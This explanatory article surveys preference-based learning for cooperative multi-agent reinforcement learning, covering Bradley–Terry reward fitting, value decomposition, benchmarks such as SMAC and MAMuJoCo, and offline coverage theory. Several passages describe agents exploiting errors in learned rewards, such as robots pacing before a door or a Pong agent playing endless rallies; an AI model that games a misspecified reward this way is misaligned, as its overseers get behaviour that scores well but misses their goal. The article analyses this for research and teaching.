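# Learning from preferences in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

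## What does it mean for a team of agents to learn from comparisons?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well things went, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in one environment, and in its cooperative form the agents share a goal. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the reward with comparisons. A person, or a program standing in for a person, looks at two recordings of behaviour and marks the better one, and the agent learns from many such comparisons. Researchers have trained single agents this way since the early 2010s. There is much less research on teams, and *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) cites only a few earlier studies.

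Two robots have to carry a table through a doorway. Each has a camera that covers little beyond its own end of the table, and they have no radio link. Their owner wants the table on the other side, level and unscratched. The owner would recognise a good run at once but has no formula for scoring one.

### The cooperative task

The usual mathematical model for such a problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it by these parts:

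- a set of agents, each with its own set of actions;
- a set of states, and the probability of moving from one state to the next under each joint action (the combination of everyone's actions at one step);
- a set of observations for each agent, with the probability of receiving them;
- one reward function R(s, a), which gives the whole team a single number for joint action a in state s;
- a time limit, or a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

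The state is the exact position of the table, the door frame and both robots, and neither robot has access to it. At each step both robots pick an action, the table moves, each robot gets a new camera image, and the team gets one number as its reward. The task is cooperative because the robots share this reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. One camera image is rarely enough to locate the table, so a robot's policy normally uses its whole history of observations and actions. Each robot draws its action independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. A joint policy of this form is called a product policy.

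The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, three steps with a reward of 1 each give a return of 2.71. The V-function gives the expected return from a given situation if all agents follow their current policies. The Q-function gives the expected return if the team first takes a particular joint action and then follows those policies. A large Q for "both lift now" means that lifting now tends to lead to a high return. Amato defines both functions on histories, because the agents never observe the state. Many papers, including Bui and colleagues', write a state in their formulas for convenience but use the agents' joint observations in their code.

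The goal is to find the joint policy with the highest expected return. The computation this requires grows polynomially with the size of the problem for one agent that sees the full state, but for a Dec-POMDP the worst case is, as Amato puts it, "essentially doubly exponential". Exact solutions are therefore limited to tiny problems, and practical methods approximate the best joint policy.

### Learning online and offline

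In online learning, the team repeatedly acts, collects experience and improves. If the robots overestimate the value of a sharp left turn, they try it, hit the frame and correct the estimate. In offline learning, the learner cannot test its estimates this way. It has only a fixed set of recordings from some behaviour policy, which may be an older controller, a human operator or a mixture. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Few is More*, recommend offline learning where past data are plentiful and live trials are expensive or dangerous.

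Learning only from recorded behaviour leads to distribution shift. A learner that improves on the recorded behaviour will favour actions the recordings do not contain, and it may badly overestimate their value with no new experience to correct the error. Teams make this worse because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two robots with five actions each have 25 joint actions, while ten have nearly ten million, and no set of recordings covers more than a small fraction of those. *Offline-to-Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on this exponential growth.

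("Offline" has a second meaning in the multi-agent literature. Amato points out that some authors use it for any training phase that comes before deployment, even one with unlimited simulated trials. Here it always means learning from a fixed set of recordings.)

Most work on preferences for teams is offline and uses a set-up taken from single-agent learning. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes a current single-agent version, with a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour without rewards and labels on some pairs of segments. A segment is a fixed-length stretch of a recording. Each label marks the first segment as better, the second as better, or the two as equal.

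### Why not just write down a reward?

Writing a reward by hand is hard, and harder for a team. The owner of the robots could give 1 point when the table clears the door and nothing otherwise. This sparse reward matches the goal but is nearly useless early on, when every run fails and gets the same score. A dense reward gives points along the way, but if it rewards forward progress, the robots may ram the door frame. A penalty for tilting could then teach them to stand still. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) add that rewards are harder to balance when agents have different jobs, as when some robots explore while others stand guard, and that qualities such as "fluid teamwork" are hard to express as a formula.

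Even the field's standard tests depend on guesswork about rewards. In SMAC, a test built on battles in the video game StarCraft II, the usual reward gives points for damage dealt, plus 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning, all rescaled so that a perfect run scores 20, according to *Shapley Machine* (2025). Nothing in StarCraft makes a win worth twenty kills, so someone had to choose that ratio, and presumably it worked.

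Comparisons require less of the owner, who watches two short clips and picks one without having to decide how many scratches equal one second of delay. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the paper that made the approach popular, Christiano and colleagues let people choose either clip, call a tie, or decline to compare. The researchers left the pairs that people declined to compare out of the data.

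A better-or-worse label carries at most one bit of information about a whole segment, so the learner needs many labels. Comparing segments may also get harder as the team grows. Mu and colleagues argue that a judge who has to weigh attackers, defenders and supporters at once will tire and make mistakes. How well people cope is largely untested, since Bui and colleagues found no human-labelled comparisons for multi-agent tasks and generated their own labels, some by rule and some with a language model.

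### From comparisons to numbers

To learn from the labels, the learner needs a link between "this clip is better" and the rewards in the Dec-POMDP. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards of two segments. Then

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

Suppose the robots collect a total reward of 3 in one clip and 2 in the other. Since exp(3) ≈ 20.1 and exp(2) ≈ 7.4, the probability that the judge prefers the first clip is 20.1 / 27.5, or about 0.73. The judge will pick the worse clip roughly one time in four, which the model treats as noise. Learning starts from the judge's labels and searches for the rewards that make those labels most probable.

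The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Segments worth 103 and 102 also give 0.73, so comparisons between segments of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. Doubling all rewards, however, turns 3 against 2 into 6 against 4 and raises the probability to 0.88, so large rewards imply that the judge is consistent. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins.

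The model also makes the convenient assumption that a judge values a clip by adding up the rewards at each step. Christiano and colleagues left out discounting, which amounts to assuming that the judge does not care when in the clip something happens. A real owner might care far more about the worst moment than about the sum, so that dropping the table once outweighs any amount of smooth walking.

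For a team, the segment contains every agent's actions, and the agents share the total reward. If the owner prefers the clip worth 3, we can't tell from the label whether both robots did well or one did well while the other got in the way. This ambiguity causes much of the difficulty in this subject.

### Train together, act apart

There are two obvious ways to train the robots, and both have a flaw. The first treats them as a single agent and learns one policy over their joint actions. This requires a central controller, which the robots can't have without a radio link, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. Training can fail even with two agents. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) found that central training often left one agent active and the other "lazy". Once the first robot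 carries competently, any experiment by the second tilts the table and lowers the team's reward, so the second learns to do as little as possible.

The other obvious way is to let each robot learn alone from the team's reward. But then each robot's surroundings keep changing, because its partner is learning too. Each robot also receives what Sunehag and colleagues call spurious rewards. For example, the table rises because of something the partner did out of view, and the robot credits its own last move.

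Most of the field has adopted a compromise called centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). During training, usually in a simulator or laboratory, the algorithm may use any information, including the true state and all the agents' observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato knows of no formal definition of CTDE, and he counts any method that trains with information the agents will lack during execution.

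That leaves the question of what to learn centrally. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) addresses a dilemma. Only a global Q-function, which takes the state and the joint action as input, properly captures how the agents' actions interact. But such a function is difficult to learn for many agents, and a robot that sees only its own camera image can't use even a perfect one to choose its action. The algorithm therefore learns a local Q-function for each agent and combines these into a global one through a mixing network. It compares the global value with the team's reward and propagates the error back through the mixing network to update every local function. After training, the mixing network is discarded, and each robot picks the action with the highest value under its local function.

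This only works if the robots' separate choices add up to the right joint choice. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, gave the requirement its name, the individual-global-max condition (IGM). It holds when the joint action that maximises the global Q-function consists of exactly the actions that maximise the local ones:

argmax Q(h, a) = (argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)),

where h stands for the histories and a for the actions.

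Sunehag and colleagues' value-decomposition network (VDN) guarantees the condition most simply, by making the global value a sum, Q = Q₁ + … + Qₙ, which is largest when each term is largest. Rashid and colleagues' QMIX allows any monotonic mixing, meaning that the global value never falls when a local value rises, and enforces this by keeping the mixing weights at zero or above. Separate small networks produce those weights from the true state, so the same local values can count for more in a doorway than in an open hall. In both methods, the local values are scores for ranking actions and, despite their name, don't estimate any agent's expected return.

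The difference shows in a single moment of the table task, when each robot can lift or wait. Consider three possible sets of team values:

| Situation | Both lift | One lifts | Both wait | Sum (VDN) can represent it | Monotonic mixing (QMIX) can represent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lift helps by itself | 10 | 5 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Lifting helps only if both do it | 10 | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
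| A lone lift tips the table | 10 | −5 | 0 | no | no |

In the middle row, if lifting has a local value of 1 and waiting 0, we can get the correct team value in every case by adding the two local values, subtracting 1, replacing any negative result with zero and multiplying by 10. The result never falls as a local value rises, so monotonic mixing can represent this row, although a simple sum cannot. In the last row, monotonic mixing also fails. Lifting is better than waiting if the partner lifts and worse if the partner waits, so no fixed ranking of a robot's own actions is correct in both cases. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that QMIX cannot perfectly represent values for which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same time step.

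IGM can still hold in that last row, because local values of 1 for lifting and 0 for waiting pick out the best joint action, which is for both robots to lift. Son and colleagues point out that, in general, sums and monotonic mixing are sufficient for IGM but not necessary. A mixing network can also pick the right actions even when its values are wrong. If recordings of the last situation contain all four joint actions equally often, the best-fitting sum still ranks lifting above waiting. But if each robot independently waited nine times out of ten in the recordings, lifting averages −3.5 (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5) and waiting averages −0.5. Robots that follow the best-fitting sum would then always wait, and an offline learner can't collect new recordings to correct this.

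Some methods give each agent its own policy network and use the mixed value only to train it, so the mixing no longer has to be monotonic, though more expressive mixing is harder to train. *FACMAC* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2020) tested non-monotonic mixing and solved a pursuit task that methods with monotonic mixing could not solve, but the non-monotonic version did clearly worse on the harder StarCraft maps.

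### The test environments

Robots with tables are rare in the literature. Most of the evidence comes from three simulated environments.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduces **SMAC**, which uses small battles from StarCraft II without the game's economy and grand strategy. Each agent controls one soldier or creature with a limited range of sight, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. The 14 scenarios range from 2 to 27 allied units. In one, five marines face six; in another, two large walkers face 64 small, fast attackers. Winning takes coordination, such as concentrating fire on one enemy at a time without wasting shots on a target that is already dying. Success is the share of battles won, and running out of time counts as a loss.

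Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) created SMACv2 because SMAC turned out to be too predictable. They trained agents that saw only their own identity and the current time step, and so could only replay a memorised sequence of actions. These agents still learned a decent policy on all but four SMAC maps. SMACv2 draws unit types and starting positions at random for every battle and gives units their true sight and attack ranges. Agents restricted in the same way failed on every SMACv2 map. The benchmark has battles for each of the game's three races, with equal teams of 5, 10 or 20 units, or with the agents outnumbered 10 to 11 or 20 to 23.

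**MAMuJoCo**, which Peng and colleagues introduced alongside FACMAC, is the benchmark most similar to the table example. It divides the joints of one simulated robot among several agents, which must work together to move it. For instance, the two-legged runner HalfCheetah has six joints, which can be split between two agents with three each or among six agents with one each. Peng and colleagues justify this setup by noting that communication inside real robots can be slow or faulty. Actions are continuous motor commands rather than choices from a short list, and performance is measured by return rather than win rate.

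All three environments have a built-in score, so researchers can hide it during training, supply comparisons instead, and use the score afterwards to measure how well the team performs. A two-phase method first fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the policies on that reward with an ordinary multi-agent algorithm. A one-phase method fits the value functions or the policies directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

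## How does learning a reward first and a policy second work for a team?

The two-phase method lets researchers reuse existing tools: a supervised learner for the reward and an ordinary multi-agent algorithm for the policies. For the two robots with the table, the offline version runs like this:

1. Cut the recorded runs into segments of equal length and draw pairs of segments.
2. Ask the owner, or a program standing in for the owner, which segment of each pair is better.
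3. Fit a reward function that takes both robots' observations and their joint action and returns one number per step.
4. Use that function to write a reward next to every recorded step, including steps in runs that nobody compared.
5. Give the relabelled recordings to an offline multi-agent algorithm, which produces one policy per robot.

Step 4 extends a few labels to a lot of data. *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 labelled pairs for each StarCraft dataset and another 3,000 unlabelled pairs.

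The fitting in step 3 minimises the cross-entropy, which for one pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gave to the owner's choice. If the segments have totals of 3 and 2, the model gives the first a probability of 0.73. The loss is then −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the owner picks the first segment, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the owner picks the second. In the second case, training changes the rewards more to make the owner's choice more probable. A tie counts as half a choice for each segment.

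A preference label doesn't identify which steps made a segment better or worse. A segment's total is the sum of its steps' predicted rewards, so one label pushes the reward for every step of the preferred segment up equally and the reward for every step of the other one down. If the robots carried the table well for nine steps and hit the door frame on the tenth, a lost comparison counts against all ten. The reward model can learn that the collision was at fault only because other pairs show good carrying without a collision.

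In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues ran the two phases in a loop for a single agent. The agent acted, people compared clips of one to two seconds, and the reward function and the policy were both updated as labels came in. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. With 1,400 computer-generated labels, the results were slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned function also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before success. The offline version for teams has the same two phases but does not repeat them in a loop.

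### The constant that comparisons leave open

Comparisons of equal-length segments can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward, but that constant can matter a great deal when runs differ in length. Suppose the true reward is −1 for every step until the table is through the door, with a further −3 for each scratch. A clean run of 5 steps earns −5 and a clean run of 20 steps earns −20, so the robots should hurry.

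Adding 2 to the reward at every step leaves the predicted labels the same, but the quick run now earns +5 and the slow one +20. Robots that maximise this reward will carry the table up and down in front of the door for as long as they can.

The problem arises because the robots collect no reward after a run ends. Whether they gain by continuing depends on whether a typical step's reward is above or below zero, which can't be determined from the comparisons. If all runs have the same number of steps, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't change their ranking. Comparisons between whole runs of different lengths would also solve the problem, because adding 2 to each step's reward would raise the total for a 5-step run by 10 and the total for a 20-step run by 40.

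Christiano and colleagues noticed that the "position of the rewards is underdetermined" and rescaled the learned rewards to have a mean of zero. This sets the constant added to every reward, but the labels don't determine which constant is right. They also made all runs the same length. When a simulated robot fell over, it received a penalty and continued, whereas the standard version of the task would have ended. They made this change because endings give away information about the goal, but it also keeps the constant from affecting which policy is best, since the constant now changes every run's total reward by the same amount.

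StarCraft battles can end early because they stop when one side is dead. A learned reward that is too high at every step therefore favours long battles, and one that is too low favours short ones, including quick defeats. An offline learner that stays close to its recordings is less affected by these errors, because it can prolong a battle only in ways that appear in the recordings.

### Weighting the moments and the agents

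A plain sum also assumes that the judge gives every moment equal weight. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced it with a weighted sum for single agents. In their version, the Bradley–Terry model compares the totals

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H,

where H is the length of the segment, each r is a reward and each w says how much that step counted in the judgement. Both come from a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The reward at a given step depends on everything up to that step, so a second bump against the frame can cost more than the first. The weights depend on the whole segment and add up to 1.

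When Kim and colleagues relabel the data for the second phase, they keep the rewards but drop the weights, so the policy learner maximises a different quantity from the one the first phase fitted to the labels. For example, a three-step segment with rewards of 1, 1 and −1 and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 has a weighted total of −0.6, which marks it as a bad segment dominated by its last step. The policy learner adds up the unweighted rewards and gets +1.

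In their experiments, the rewards still worked well. They collected labels from real people, fitted several reward models to the same labels, and trained policies with the same single-agent offline algorithm each time. The scores are averages over eight runs, and higher is better.

| Tasks | True reward | Preference Transformer | Recurrent network | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 49.4 | 24.3 | 20.2 |
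| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 83.7 | 71.0 | 62.4 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 74.7 | 68.7 | 72.8 |

The plain network scores each step separately, and the recurrent network is an older design with a memory of earlier steps. The Preference Transformer's gain is largest in the mazes, where the robot has to travel a long route. Even there, training on the true reward gives better results, with a score of 44.4 in the hardest maze against 19.6 for the Preference Transformer.

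*Decoding Global Preferences* (Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to teams with the Multi-Agent Preference Transformer (MAPT), which chains transformers together to capture dependencies over time and between agents. According to Kou and colleagues, a segment's score is a sum of individual agents' rewards, weighted by agent and time step. When the table goes through smoothly because one robot stopped to let the other turn, the model can in principle put most of the weight on that robot and that moment.

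The model still infers the weights from judgments of the whole team, so it can divide the credit wrongly. A transformer trained on many different pairs may learn the right split, and some researchers also add labels for individual agents. Zhu and colleagues report substantial improvements in cooperative tasks and write that the learned reward "closely resembles" rewards designed by experts.

### Does the learned reward match the true one?

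Kou and colleagues disagree. They plotted MAPT's predicted reward against the true reward on MMM2, a hard SMAC map on which soldiers fight alongside a medical aircraft. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prediction axis runs from about −2 to 6. They conclude that MAPT "fails to reconstruct the underlying global rewards".

The difference in ranges is weak evidence, because comparisons don't determine the reward's additive constant and the weights change its scale. Training depends more on whether better steps get higher predicted rewards, and Kou and colleagues report no correlation for that. They also deliberately made their data difficult by mixing well-trained and poorly trained agents in the same team, and they were presenting a rival method.

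Their training results are stronger evidence. For each of twelve SMAC maps, they built a low-quality and a medium-quality dataset, and they used a script to produce the labels from the true reward. They then ran the same offline multi-agent algorithm, ICQ, with the true reward and with each of four learned rewards. The reward models even received extra labels for single agents. Each result is an average over five training runs. A perfect SMAC score is 20. The first column of numbers below averages their published results over all 24 datasets.

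| Reward used to train the team | Mean of 24 datasets | MMM2, medium | 10 marines against 11, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 8.9 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| Plain network | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Recurrent network | 4.9 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| Preference Transformer | 5.5 | 6.7 | 9.6 |
| MAPT | 4.6 | 5.8 | 10.1 |
| None (imitate all recordings) | 5.3 | 3.2 | 5.1 |

A team trained on a learned reward can occasionally do better than one trained on the true reward, as happened with MAPT on 5 of 24 datasets. But on 14 of the 24, a team that imitated all the recordings, good and bad, did better than one trained on MAPT's reward. On average, MAPT also did worse than the simpler Preference Transformer, which has no components designed for teams.

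Some of these results call for caution. On the medium dataset for eight marines against eight, all four learned rewards led to a return of exactly 2.7, which looks more like a collapse in training than four equally bad rewards. The imitation scores for two maps are identical, including their standard deviations, so there may be copying errors. A low return could also mean either that the reward was wrong or that its scale did not suit ICQ's settings. Still, the gap between 8.9 and 4.6 is large, and both results came from the same learner.

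### How policy training exploits errors

A reward model can predict most labels correctly and still lead to a bad policy. Policy training searches for behaviour with a high predicted reward, and behaviour can score high because it is good or because the model overrates it. The search favours both kinds, so the model's errors are worse on the chosen behaviour than on average.

Larger teams have more joint actions, so the policy search is more likely to find one whose reward the model greatly overestimates. As a rough illustration, suppose all joint actions are equally good and the model's errors are independent draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Two robots with five actions each have 25 joint actions, and the largest overestimate among them is about 2 on average. Ten such robots have nearly ten million joint actions, and the average largest overestimate is a little over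 5. Real reward models make related errors on similar actions, so the largest overestimate probably grows more slowly than this, but it still grows with team size.

Christiano and colleagues saw the effect in the video game Pong. When they fitted the reward only to comparisons from early in training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, which caused problems once the agent reached situations that those clips did not contain.

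Fresh comparisons can correct this, because people see the rallies and can rank them lower. Recent online methods for teams do something similar. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) collects new comparisons from the current policies at every round, and *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines preference learning with online policy training. Offline training can't collect comparisons of new behaviour, so the best protection is a policy learner that stays close to the recordings.

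### OMIGA, a cautious second phase

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Global-to-Local Value Regularization*, designed such a learner and called it OMIGA. Bui and colleagues use it as the second phase of the two-phase method that they compare with their own. OMIGA maximises the reward minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. At each step the penalty is α log(π/μ), where π is the probability of the joint action under the new policy, μ is its probability under the behaviour policy, and α sets the strength. The best policy then has a simple form:

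π(a|o) = μ(a|o) · exp((Q(o, a) − V(o)) / α).

Here o stands for the observations, and Q and V include the penalty. The formula takes the recorded behaviour and shifts probability towards actions with a high Q.

Suppose a single robot lifts 20% of the time and waits 80% of the time in the recordings, and lifting has a Q of 1 and waiting a Q of 0. With α = 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of lifting by exp(2), or about 7.4, so the robot lifts 65% of the time. With α = 5, it would lift only 23% of the time. An action with zero probability in the recordings keeps zero probability, however large its estimated value.

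For a team, OMIGA applies linear mixing to both functions. The global Q is a weighted sum of local Q-functions plus a constant, and the global V uses the same weights and constant for the local V-functions. The weights are never negative and depend on all the agents' observations. Training repeats three updates:

- Fit each agent's V to its Q. The fitted V is a kind of average over recorded actions that leans towards the best ones.
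- Fit the local Q-functions and the mixing weights by making (r + γV(o′) − Q(o, a))² small, where o′ is the next observation and V and Q are the global values.
- Train each agent's policy to imitate its recorded actions, giving each action the weight exp(wᵢ(Qᵢ − Vᵢ)/α), where wᵢ is the agent's mixing weight.

All three use only actions from the dataset, so the algorithm never has to estimate the value of an action that isn't in it. Wang and colleagues tested OMIGA with true rewards against four other offline algorithms on 12 datasets from MAMuJoCo and 12 from SMAC, and it had the highest average return on 22 of the 24. Returns sometimes varied greatly between training runs. On one dataset for a hopping robot, the mean was 860 and the standard deviation was 709.

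In the two-phase method, the learned reward replaces r in the second update, so its errors carry over into the value estimates and the policy. If the reward model overrates a behaviour by 0.1 at every step and γ is 0.99, the error in the long-run value is 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10. The policy update weights actions exponentially, so with α = 0.5 and a mixing weight of 1, overestimating an action's Q by 0.5 multiplies its weight by about 2.7. OMIGA keeps the team close to the behaviour in the dataset, but the team can still copy bad behaviour from the dataset if the reward model overrates it.

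The scale of the learned reward causes another problem. Doubling every reward has the same effect on OMIGA's policy as halving α, so a larger scale lets the policy depart further from the data. Bradley–Terry fitting sets the scale by how often the judge seems to err. A script that always prefers the higher true total never errs, and once a model ranks all the training pairs correctly, training can keep lowering the loss just by making the rewards larger. How far the policy departs from the data may then depend on when reward training stopped. Wang and colleagues found that OMIGA performed very poorly on one SMAC map when α was very small. Christiano and colleagues guarded against such problems by rescaling the rewards to a fixed spread and assuming that the judge answers at random 10% of the time.

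### What the reward model leaves out, and why that can help

The first phase also ignores the dynamics (which states follow from which actions), because the cross-entropy loss contains the states and actions in the labelled segments but no transition probabilities. The loss therefore weights an error by how often it affects a labelled pair, regardless of its later effect on the team. If the approach to the doorway and a corner of the hall appear equally often in the labelled segments, errors in both get the same weight, even though misjudging the approach affects every run and misjudging the corner may affect none.

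Judges consider what is likely to happen after a clip ends. If a clip stops just before the table hits the frame, the owner will probably mark it down because of the coming collision. The reward model can fit this label only by giving the approach a low reward. Policy learning then penalizes the robots for both the approach and the collision, so the same collision counts against them twice.

Bui and colleagues give the mismatch between the phases as one of their main reasons for using a one-phase method. They replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry model with Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], where E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state, so the labels train value functions that take the next states into account. They also object that two-phase methods need large sets of comparisons to cover the states and actions. This is true, but it is little reason to prefer their own method, which they say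 also depends on a large number of comparisons.

People can inspect a separate reward model, as Kou and colleagues did when they plotted MAPT's predictions. The owner of the robots could check whether a scratched table gets a lower reward, and find any error before anyone trains a policy. A one-phase method gives up this advantage. A Q-function is harder to check because each of its values combines the reward for the present step with a forecast of later rewards.

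Learning the reward separately also leaves the choice of policy learner open. Christiano and colleagues used one algorithm for Atari games and another for simulated robots, but fitted rewards the same way for both. If a team performs badly with ICQ, researchers can try OMIGA on the same relabelled data without collecting new labels. Christiano and colleagues also estimate that a separate reward model cut the amount of interaction that needed human feedback by roughly a factor of 1,000, because the model can score as much further experience as policy training requires.

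Because the learned reward leaves out the dynamics, it can still be useful when they change. If the owner buys a heavier table, the old Q-functions become wrong because the same push now has a different effect. But the owner still wants the table level and unscratched, so the robots could train again on the old reward, as long as their new runs resemble the ones the owner compared.

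## How much of the joint behaviour must the comparisons cover?

A team of five agents with ten actions each has 100,000 joint actions in every situation. Only 45 of these differ from a given joint action in exactly one agent's choice, because each of the five agents has nine alternatives. An offline learner can't try actions itself, so it matters a great deal whether the recordings must contain all 100,000 joint actions, the best one and its 45 neighbours, or just the best one.

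In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) began the theoretical study of this question for comparisons. Their setting is broader than teamwork, since each agent may have its own reward. Each pair of recordings has a separate label for every agent. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy where no agent can raise its own return by changing only its own policy.

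### Three degrees of coverage

A dataset covers a policy if every action the policy might take, in every situation it might reach, also has a positive probability under the behaviour policy. Coverage is measured by the largest ratio of the first probability to the second, and a smaller ratio means better coverage. If the best policy always lifts and the recorded robots lifted 1% of the time, the ratio is 100, and the learner needs correspondingly more data.

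| Coverage | What the recordings must contain | Joint actions in one situation (five agents, ten actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy | The target policy, such as an equilibrium | 1 |
| Unilateral | An equilibrium, and every joint policy that differs from it in one agent | 46 |
| Uniform | Every joint action in every situation | 100,000 |

The counts apply to an equilibrium without randomness. In a longer task, one agent deviating from the equilibrium can also lead to situations that never arise at equilibrium, and unilateral coverage includes those.

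Zhang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough to find an equilibrium. Their proof uses a type of example from Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, whose version has observed rewards. One player picks a row and wants a high number, and the other picks a column and wants a low one:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
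| **a₂** | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The recordings contain every combination except (a₂, b₁). The equilibrium is (a₁, b₁) if the missing number is 0 and (a₂, b₂) if it is 1. The recordings include both equilibria but look the same in either game, so the learner can't tell which game it is in.

The learner can't avoid this problem by randomising either. Suppose its policy plays a₁ with probability p and b₁ with probability q. The Nash gap adds up what each player could gain by switching alone. This gap is at least 0.5 − 0.25(p + q) if the missing number is 0, and at least 0.25(p + q) if it is 1. The two bounds add up to 0.5, so the gap is at least 0.25 in at least one of the games, however many recordings there are. Replacing the rewards with comparisons can't help, since anyone who had the rewards could generate the comparisons from them.

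Unilateral coverage removes the problem. The learner computes a high estimate of what each agent could earn by switching and a low estimate of what it earns now, and picks the joint policy with the smallest gap between them. If the recordings cover an equilibrium and all its single-agent departures, both estimates are accurate there, so the equilibrium has a small estimated gap. The policy the learner picks has an estimated gap at least as small, and its true gap is no larger than that estimate, because the first estimate is high and the second is low. Cui and Du (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus*, used this construction for games with observed rewards and showed that the data requirement grows with the sum of the agents' action counts, which is 50 in the example above, and not with their product of 100,000.

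### Does a team with a shared reward need this much?

The game in Zhang and colleagues' proof is also zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, so it is not a cooperative task. The example stops working if the players share the reward. Suppose two robots both want the highest number in the table. If the missing number is 0, their best joint action is (a₂, b₂), which is in the recordings, and a cautious learner will choose it. If it is 1, the best joint action is (a₂, b₁), which is not in the recordings. The recordings then lack single-policy coverage of the best policy, so this case cannot show whether such coverage is enough.

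Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) proved in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that, for a single learner, comparisons covering one good policy are sufficient to learn a policy almost as good. A fully cooperative team is mathematically one learner that chooses joint actions, so this result applies to it. Their algorithm first fits a reward function to the comparisons and keeps every other reward function that explains the labels nearly as well. For each policy, it then finds the reward function under which that policy does worst relative to the recorded behaviour, and it chooses the policy whose worst case is best. A policy that relies on unrecorded joint actions scores badly because at least one of the remaining reward functions gives those actions a low value.

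The robots have to act independently, so they can't use every joint policy. But the proof only requires the chosen policy's worst case to be at least as good as the target's, so the learner can restrict its search to product policies, as long as the target is one of them. Computation is the harder obstacle. Zhan and colleagues note that the search is hard in general even for one agent, and they offer a practical approximation.

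In a cooperative task, then, the theorem about equilibria is no reason to record all 45 neighbours of the best joint action. It still applies in a narrower sense, because without those recordings the learner may be unable to tell which recorded choice is an equilibrium. Suppose the recordings show that the robots earn 0.5 if both turn left and 0.5 if both turn right. Unknown to the learner, one other combination earns 1 and the rest earn 0. If that combination is the first robot turning right while the second waits, "both left" is an equilibrium and "both right" is not. If it is the first robot turning left while the second waits, the reverse is true. The learner can't tell these cases apart, but either recorded choice earns as much as the equilibrium it was supposed to find.

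An equilibrium can also be a poor result for a team. In the earlier example where the table tips if only one robot lifts, both robots waiting is an equilibrium because neither gains by lifting alone. Its Nash gap is zero, but the team earns 0 instead of the 10 it would get if both lifted.

### Why comparisons need more than observed rewards do

When recordings include rewards, the learner can evaluate each step separately, so the data only has to include every step of the good policy somewhere, even if no single recording contains them all. Zhan and colleagues proved that this coverage is not enough when the learner has only comparisons of whole runs, even when the true reward is a sum over steps.

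For example, suppose each run has two steps, and at each step the robots perform either manoeuvre A or manoeuvre B. The recordings contain only AB and BA, equally often, and the judge finds them equally good. A might earn 1 each time and B 0, which would make AA best, or the reverse, which would make BB best, and AB and BA total 1 in both cases. Each manoeuvre appears in half the recordings at each step, so a learner that saw the reward at each step could easily tell whether AA or BB is best, but no number of comparisons between these runs can show this.

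The same recordings contain all the information the learner needs about the transitions, since they show which state followed each joint action. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) therefore state two separate coverage conditions in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*. They describe each state and joint action by a list of numbers called features. The transition condition concerns the features that occur at each step, while the reward condition concerns the differences between the feature totals of two compared runs. Comparing AB with BA provides only one such difference. Recordings of a flawless expert are even worse for learning rewards, because if all runs are alike, every difference is zero and each label is equally likely to favour either run.

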